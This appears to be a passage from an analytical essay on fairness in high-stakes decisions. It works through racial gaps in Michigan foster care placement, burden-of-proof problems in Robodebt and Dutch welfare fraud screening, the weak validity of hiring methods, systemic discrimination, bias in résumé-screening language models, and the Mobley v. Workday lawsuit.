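The last figure combines the other two. A child enters foster care only if a screener orders an investigation and an investigator then recommends placement, so the probability of placement is the product of the two rates. Let s be the rate at which screeners order investigations and d the rate at which investigators place the children they see. With B for Black children and W for white children, the difference between the products is

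s(B) × d(B) − s(W) × d(W) = [s(B) − s(W)] × d(W) + [d(B) − d(W)] × s(B).

The first term is the screeners' contribution and the second is the investigators'. Investigators place about 3 percent of the white children they see, and screeners order investigations for 63 percent of Black children. At these averages, the screeners contribute roughly 5.0 × 0.03 = 0.15 points and the investigators 1.7 × 0.63 = 1.07 points. The full calculation treats at-risk children and others separately, and attributes 13 to 19 percent of the gap to screeners. An agency that trained only its investigators would leave the screeners' part in place. Reports to the hotline come before screening, and the study does not measure bias in who gets reported.

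### Which children does the gap harm?

The gap was much wider for children who were at risk. In this group, 8.5 percent of calls about Black children ended in foster care, compared with 4.5 percent for white children. The gap was only about half a percentage point for children who were not at risk, but about 86 percent of calls were about these children, so they still account for a large part of the overall gap.

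Baron and colleagues suggest that Michigan's child protection agency may be removing too few white children from dangerous homes. Critics of American child protection more often say that agencies remove too many Black children. The paper cites earlier Michigan research, which found that foster care reduced later maltreatment and adult crime and improved schooling for children whose placement depended on which investigator they got. If so, placement benefits at-risk children, and white children in danger were about half as likely as Black children in danger to receive it. Baron and colleagues estimate that lowering Black placement rates to match white ones would widen the gap in adult criminal convictions between Black and white people by 10 percent.

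That argument is based on the child's interests. A Black mother whose child is at risk is nearly twice as likely to lose custody as a white mother whose child is at equal risk, and she may reasonably see this as unequal treatment even if her child gains from it. Fair equality of chances cannot settle which complaint matters more until someone decides whose benefit or burden the outcome is. Since the agency says it removes children for their safety, the child's interest seems the better starting point, but the researchers acknowledge that a full assessment would also count the burden of removal on parents.

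The study measures a child's risk by whether another investigation follows within six months. That is a much lower standard than the imminent danger that is supposed to justify removal, so many of the children the study counts as at risk should probably have stayed at home. The results held up under several other measures, including whether a later investigation confirmed maltreatment and whether the child later entered foster care. If people report Black families too readily, the recorded risk for Black children is too high, and the true gap in placement is larger than the estimate.

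Noisy evidence does not seem to explain the difference. In a model like the one used for bail judges, investigators had about equally precise information for both races, and racial preferences or mistaken beliefs accounted for most of the gap. Investigators also tended to be more lenient with families of their own race. White investigators, who are the majority in Michigan, placed at-risk Black children 8.4 percentage points more often than at-risk white children, while Black investigators placed them 5.7 points less often. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) also found higher placement rates for Black children nationwide, so the pattern may not be limited to Michigan.

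### What can a second look correct?

Human review, which agencies often promise in response to worries about mistaken flags, helps an honest person if the reviewer obtains evidence that the first procedure lacked. A reviewer who only rereads the data behind the flag has no new reason to disagree with it. Suppose investigators follow up all 5,750 people flagged in the fraud example, confirm 90 percent of the cheats, and wrongly confirm 10 percent of the honest people. They will accuse 720 cheats and 495 honest people, which is far better than accusing 4,950 honest people, although about two in five of the accused will still be honest.

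The other 4,455 honest people are cleared, but only after an investigation. In Amsterdam, investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. Unequal false positive rates therefore matter even if every final decision is correct.

Now suppose the office investigates nobody and tells flagged people to prove their innocence. None of the cheats can do it, and 30 percent of the honest people also fail, because they have lost their payslips or never understood the letter. The office then bills 800 cheats and 1,485 honest people. The flags are the same as before, but flagged people now have to pay when evidence is missing, whereas a criminal court would acquit them.

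Robodebt moved the burden of proof onto welfare recipients. According to extracts from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, compliance officers had previously examined a person's file and used legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients were given an income figure for a period that might not match the time they had worked, and they had to contradict it or face a debt and possibly a 10 percent penalty. Some demands concerned income from as far back as 2010–11. Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* quotes the objection that many disadvantaged people will be unable to disprove a government claim, which compounds their disadvantage. Two people equally entitled to their benefits could thus have different outcomes because one kept better records.

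Asking claimants for some evidence can be reasonable. Someone applying for a benefit usually has her recent bank statements, and an office that had to gather everything itself would be slow and expensive. But a demand to repay money from years ago is different, particularly if the government can compel an employer to provide information and the recipient cannot. The 2021 ruling stressed the "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between recipients and the state. It seems fairer to put the burden on whoever can more easily get the missing facts, which for old debts will usually be the government.

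A person also has to know the evidence against her. Global Voices reports that people in Rotterdam did not know whether they were on the list for investigation, or why, so they had no chance to correct a mistaken entry. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australian departments explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear path to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended that the benefits agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. Otherwise someone who does not owe the debt may have to pay it and wait for a refund.

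### Why appeals did not stop Robodebt

Appeals can bring in evidence that the first decision left out. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) reports that a tribunal set aside 960 debt decisions by Centrelink, Australia's benefits office, in a year when people lodged 2,699 appeals over all kinds of welfare debt. We can't tell from these figures how many of all the debts were wrong, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, while others with equally strong cases may lack the time, confidence or documents to do so.

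Some appeals challenged averaging itself. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled five times in 2017 that Robodebt was unlawful. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* notes that these were first-tier cases, which the tribunal heard in private and did not publish. Other recipients with the same complaint therefore could not cite his rulings. A ministerial transcript, the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives the inquiry's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal rejected the use of averaging. That is about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. The government did not appeal against the rulings or change the policy.

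An appeal corrects one decision, but a faulty rule will keep producing more wrong ones. The Royal Commission therefore recommended publishing first-tier decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, and considering whether to give a body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias. Auditors would still need honest information. In April 2017 Australia's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, concluded that Robodebt was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

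Review works differently again in child protection. In Michigan, an investigator who wants to remove a child needs a supervisor to take the case to court, but Baron and colleagues report that supervisors and judges rarely disagree with the investigator. This review also applies only when somebody proposes a removal. If a screener closes the file on a child who is in danger, there is no hearing, and a young child is unlikely to know there was a decision to appeal.

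## What follows for hiring?

If merit in hiring means the ability to do the work, the usual evidence of it is so weak that an excellent applicant for a competitive job will probably be rejected.

### How well interviews and tests predict performance

Psychologists rate a selection method by its validity, the correlation between people's scores and their job performance, usually as rated by their supervisors. A correlation of 0 would make the scores useless, and a correlation of 1 would make them perfect. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives lower estimates of validity than Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. The fourth column below shows how many of the truly best tenth of applicants an employer would find by hiring the tenth with the highest scores, if scores and performance follow bell curves.

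| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, revised | Best tenth found | Black–white gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 28% | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 23% | 0.67 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 22% | 0.79 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 17% | 0.32 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 12% | 0.49 |

A structured interview puts the same planned questions to everyone. To see where the 28 percent comes from, suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and measure interview scores and performance in standard deviations from the average. The top tenth on either scale begins at 1.28. An applicant with an interview score of s has an expected performance of 0.42 × s, and actual performance varies around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.42²), or about 0.91. Her chance of truly belonging to the best tenth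 is therefore

P(J > 1.28 | s) = 1 − Φ((1.28 − 0.42 × s) / 0.91),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The chance is 21 percent for someone who only just gets the job (s = 1.28) and 40 percent for someone with an outstanding score of 2.5. Averaged over all 100 people hired, it is 28 percent. Drawing lots would give 10 percent.

Since there are as many jobs as people in the best tenth, 28 percent is also the chance that a person in that tenth gets a job. The other 72 percent are passed over for weaker applicants. The employer may still be quite satisfied, because the people it hires perform on average 0.74 standard deviations better than the average applicant.

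The estimates fell mainly because of how researchers had applied a statistical correction. People who have been hired are more alike than applicants as a whole, so scores predict performance less well among them, and researchers adjust the correlations upward to compensate. Sackett and colleagues found that researchers had taken the size of this adjustment from studies of applicants and applied it to studies of current employees, which make up about 80 percent of the evidence. Those employees had mostly been hired on grounds other than these scores. Some psychologists think it premature to downgrade ability tests on this basis, while newer data that Sackett and colleagues cite put the validity of those tests lower still, at 0.23. Validity also varies between workplaces. In about one setting in ten, a structured interview would have a validity of 0.18 or less. Combining methods helps only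 somewhat. The combinations that Sackett and colleagues examined had an average validity of 0.47, enough to find 31 percent of the best tenth.

The score gaps in the last column of the table suggest that some of these methods understate the ability of Black applicants. If ability tests have a validity of 0.31, people who differ by one standard deviation in job performance differ by only 0.31 standard deviations in test scores, on average. For performance to explain the whole score gap of 0.79, Black and white workers would have to differ in performance by 0.79 / 0.31, or about 2.5 standard deviations. The average Black worker would then perform worse than 99 percent of white workers, which is not credible. Much of the gap must therefore come from something other than job performance, and Black applicants score lower on average than white applicants who would do the job equally well. For structured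 interviews, the same calculation gives a performance difference of 0.55 standard deviations, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether those interviews also understate Black applicants' ability.

### Equal files and equal ability

An employer who applies one pass mark to everybody treats people with the same score alike, whatever the score leaves out. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2024) distinguishes this from treating equally qualified people alike. Direct discrimination is a difference in treatment between people from two groups who have the same file. Total discrimination is the difference in average outcomes between equally qualified people from the two groups. Systemic discrimination is the part of the total that remains when the decision-maker applies one rule to both groups. It arises because earlier discrimination has changed what is in the files.

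If the qualification is merit, total discrimination is exactly the gap that fair equality of chances forbids. Let H(r, g) be the share of qualified people from group g whom an employer would hire by applying the rule it uses for group r. For men (m) and women (w), total discrimination splits into two parts:

H(m, m) − H(w, w) = [H(m, m) − H(w, m)] + [H(w, m) − H(w, w)].

The first bracket measures direct discrimination because it applies two rules to the same men, and the second measures systemic discrimination because it applies one rule to both men and women.

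Suppose that 60 percent of able men but only 30 percent of equally able women have done an internship, because the firms that offer internships prefer men. A recruiter who knows nothing about this hires 80 percent of applicants with an internship and 20 percent of those without, regardless of sex. An able man's chance of being hired is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 percent, and an able woman's is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38 percent. Direct discrimination is zero and total discrimination is 18 percentage points. A second recruiter treats men the same way but hires only 70 percent of women with an internship and 15 percent of those without.

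| | Able men | Able women |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for men | 56% | 38% |
| Second recruiter's rule for women | 48% | 31.5% |

The second recruiter's total discrimination is 24.5 points (56 minus 31.5), of which 8 are direct and 16.5 systemic. If we measured direct discrimination on the women's files instead, it would be 6.5 points and the systemic part 18. Neither measure is more correct, and Bohren and colleagues sometimes average the two.

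The answer also depends on what counts as the qualification. Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists studying whether doctors recommend cancer screening equally to Black and white patients. The first compares patients with identical files and finds that white patients get slightly fewer recommendations. The second compares patients who told the same things to the nurse who wrote their files, and finds that white patients get slightly more. The third compares patients with the same cancer status and finds that white patients get many more, because Black patients less often know their family's medical history. All three are right about the comparison they made, but if screening is for people with cancer, only the third compares equally deserving patients.

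The same choice arises with the internship. If it is only a line on a résumé, lacking it makes able women look worse than they are. If it also teaches skills, some women who missed it really are less able by the time they apply, and the answer depends on whether merit means present ability.

### Measuring discrimination that happened earlier

Most field experiments in hiring measure only direct discrimination, because researchers send employers matching applications under different names. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out 4,870 such résumés. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination among Large US Employers*, sent more than 83,000 to 108 companies and found that distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Galos and Coppock (2023) reviewed 57 such experiments on gender and found an average difference of 1.2 percentage points in women's favor.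 Neither result shows whether equally able people have equally good files.

Bohren and colleagues tried to measure the missing part with two experiments. In the first, they sent about 1,000 applications to automotive firms, which they chose because earlier research had found large racial gaps there.

| Share of applications with a callback | White names | Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No work experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
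| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

An ordinary experiment with experienced applicants would have measured only the four-point gap. It would have missed that Black applicants are less likely to have experience, because employers turn them away more often when they have none. Hiring managers in the industry told the researchers that about 55 percent of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to a job offer. If each application is an independent attempt, the chance of getting a first job depends on how many openings are nearby.

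| Openings nearby | White applicant gets a first job | Black applicant gets a first job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 8 | 70% | 45% |
| 40 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The difference in experience between the races is largest when the number of openings is moderate, because with one opening few people of either race get a job and with 40 nearly everyone does. At the median of eight openings, Bohren and colleagues estimate that nearly half of the total discrimination in the next round of hiring comes from the first round. A rough calculation from the unadjusted rates gives a share of 28 to 43 percent, depending on the order of the decomposition, so the share is large but not precisely known. The firms were unusually discriminatory, so the size of the total is weak evidence about other industries.

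In their second experiment, they had a language model write letters of recommendation from identical résumés under male and female names. It wrote that Matthew had "independently spearheaded projects", while Emily had "reliably developed" software. Then 296 hiring managers each rated four candidates. Each candidate had a male name and a letter written for a man, a female name and a letter written for a man (with the name and pronouns changed), or a female name and a letter written for a woman. The table gives the men's advantage as a percentage of a standard deviation.

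| | Likelihood of hiring | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|
| Total discrimination | 28.6 | 31.4 |
| Direct (same letter, different name) | 2.0 | −11.3 |
| Systemic (female name, different letter) | 26.6 | 42.7 |

The managers responded to the letters rather than penalizing female names, and the letters differed only because the model had been told the candidate's sex. Earlier studies found similar differences in real letters, but real recruiters may react differently to them. Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues (2025) found that letters for women in the academic job market praise ability less often and hard work more often, yet the recruiters in their experiments favored women overall.

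Telling recruiters about earlier discrimination may not be enough to correct for it. In an experiment reported in the earlier version of Bohren, Hull and Imas's *Systemic Discrimination* (2022), hiring managers were told that Black applicants' thinner work histories reflected discrimination by previous employers. The managers still rated those applicants about 20 percent of a standard deviation lower, and the work histories accounted for nearly all of that gap.

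Whether time on the job corrects early mistakes depends on how employers learn. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2023) describes a model in which early discrimination fades if employers learn about workers mainly from their successes, but grows if they learn mainly from failures. In the second case, two workers of nearly equal promise can end up with very different careers.

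### When better evidence helps

If the problem is weak evidence about a group, an employer can lower that group's cutoff or learn more about its members. Reich (2021), in *Resolving the Disparate Impact of Uncertainty*, calls the second strategy "affirmative information". She considers two groups with different base rates and imperfect evidence about their members. She proves that qualified people from the group with the lower rate can have an equal chance of being accepted only if the group makes up a larger share of the people accepted than of the people qualified, or if decisions about its members are more accurate than decisions about everyone else.

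The employer with the noisy test shows the difference between the two, here for the group with an average merit of 90.

| | Merit 130 passes | Merit 110 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy test, score of 150 needed | 9% | 0.4% |
| Noisy test, score of 110 needed | 91% | 50% |
| Precise test, same standard as before | 91% | 0.4% |

The precise test helps the able applicant as much as a lower cutoff does, but it doesn't admit half the people of merit 110, as the lower cutoff would. An employer therefore has its own reasons to want the precise test.

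Real employers, however, can't buy such a test. Even the noisy test in this example has a correlation of 0.71 with merit, and the precise one has 0.95, while the best single method in the first table has 0.42. But employers can replace unstructured interviews with structured ones, which would raise an excellent applicant's chance from 17 to 28 percent and, on the figures above, also narrow the racial gap in scores. A paid trial period might do better, though it takes time and not every applicant can leave a job to do one.

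Withholding information usually works less well. Reich predicted which Americans would keep up with their rent, mortgage and utility payments from only their assets, debts and income. Among people who did pay, those with no education beyond high school were less likely to be classed as creditworthy, even though the prediction ignored education. The financial data still pulled their estimates toward a lower average, as an address can.

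More evidence about everybody can also widen a gap. *Access to Population-Level Signaling as a Source of Inequality* (Immorlica, Ligett and Ziani, 2018) studies two schools whose equally good students apply to a university. One school passes on its students' grades. The other chooses its recommendations to get as many students admitted as possible, but the university knows the school's policy and admits only applicants who are at least 50 percent likely to be able. Employers who hire graduates are in much the same position as the university.

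Suppose that 40 percent of students at each school are able and that grades are right 70 percent of the time. A student with a high grade is then 61 percent likely to be able, so the university admits her. The second school also recommends a third of the students with low grades, the most it can add while keeping its recommendation worth acting on. The university then introduces a public test that is also right 70 percent of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the grades.

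| | Able students admitted, school that reports grades | Able students admitted, strategic school | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| Public test | 49% | 70% | 21 points |

At the school that reports grades, a student with a high grade and a low test score is only 40 percent likely to be able, so the university now turns her away. Students there need both a high grade and a high test score. The strategic school can withhold grades and recommend everyone with a high test score, so its students need only the high score. The test makes the university's decisions more accurate, but it also more than doubles the gap in admission chances between equally able students at the two schools. A perfect test would not have this effect, nor would an imperfect one if both schools had to disclose their grades.

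### One system, many employers

An applicant wrongly rejected by one employer can usually apply to another. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects a deserving applicant 30 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If they all use one screening system that gives her the same result every time, the chance is 30 percent. On average seven employers accept her in both cases, so the difference does not appear in error rates or expected outcomes.

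Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that arbitrary decisions by algorithms are a moral problem because they can exclude a person from many jobs. An employer who rejects an applicant for a silly reason may do her no serious wrong, since she has no right to that particular job. But when the same reason excludes her from a large part of the labor market, she loses important opportunities and can't get around the obstacle by applying elsewhere.

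This argument doesn't depend on race or sex. An able applicant whose résumé has an unusual layout has a complaint even if the system misjudges equal shares of every group. Weak evidence is also more worrying when many employers share it. An applicant in the best tenth has a 72 percent chance of being rejected after a structured interview for a job that takes one applicant in ten. Ten employers who interviewed her independently would all reject her about 4 percent of the time, but if they shared one interview score, they would all reject her 72 percent of the time.

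Complete independence between employers is unrealistic, because ten human recruiters who read the same thin résumé will tend to make the same mistake. But even a few employers who decide independently can greatly reduce the chance that all ten reject the applicant. If five of the ten share a system and the others decide independently, that chance falls from 30 percent to 0.3⁶, or about 7 in 10,000.

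### Language models that read résumés

Employers increasingly use language models to sort applications, and researchers usually test these models as they test human recruiters, by changing the name on a résumé. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. The models scored women somewhat higher than men with similar résumés and Black men somewhat lower, enough to change the chance of being hired by an estimated one to three percentage points. Newer models have replaced those five, so the size and even the direction of the differences may have changed.

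This design holds the file fixed, so it measures direct discrimination. A model could pass the test perfectly and still favor able men over equally able women if the letters it reads describe men as independent and women as reliable. This matters in practice when referees use language models to write the letters, as Bohren and colleagues did. Removing names from applications would not help, because the difference is in the text of the letters.

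Testing for total discrimination requires a measure of qualification that doesn't come from the file. Work trials for a random sample of applicants could supply one, much as random audits do for tax returns. The trials would cost far more than changing names on résumés, but they would also show how many good applicants the model misses.

### Mobley v. Workday

A federal case in California may decide how American law applies to screening systems that many employers share. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued the software company Workday in February 2023, alleging that its tools discriminate by race, age and disability. As Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, the court rejected his argument that Workday is an employment agency but accepted that it could be an "agent" of its customers, because they may have delegated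 the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it. This matters for shared systems because each employer would otherwise answer only for its own share of an applicant's rejections.

In May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim go forward as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the standard at that stage was lenient, and that Mobley met it by alleging a unified policy of using Workday's recommendations to score, sort, rank or screen people. Workday has argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants against disparate impact. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have agreed, while the California district court disagreed in 2017. In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed too.

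Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It also asked the judge not to certify nationwide classes, which could include millions of applicants, for race, sex, age and disability claims. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, but Workday says that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up, and that the customers' own recruiters decide whom to reject. If so, employers that use the same vendor may still make separate decisions, and the risk that an applicant is shut out everywhere is smaller than one would expect from the number of customers. The court has not ruled on these arguments and will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

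Workday also says that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence in Workday's favor because almost every unsuccessful application ends in rejection or silence. A better test would compare how often equally qualified older and younger applicants fail at each kind of employer. The records don't yet allow that comparison. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data obtained from the company don't include it. Adding ages would show whether older applicants fail more often, but not whether they were equally able to do the jobs.
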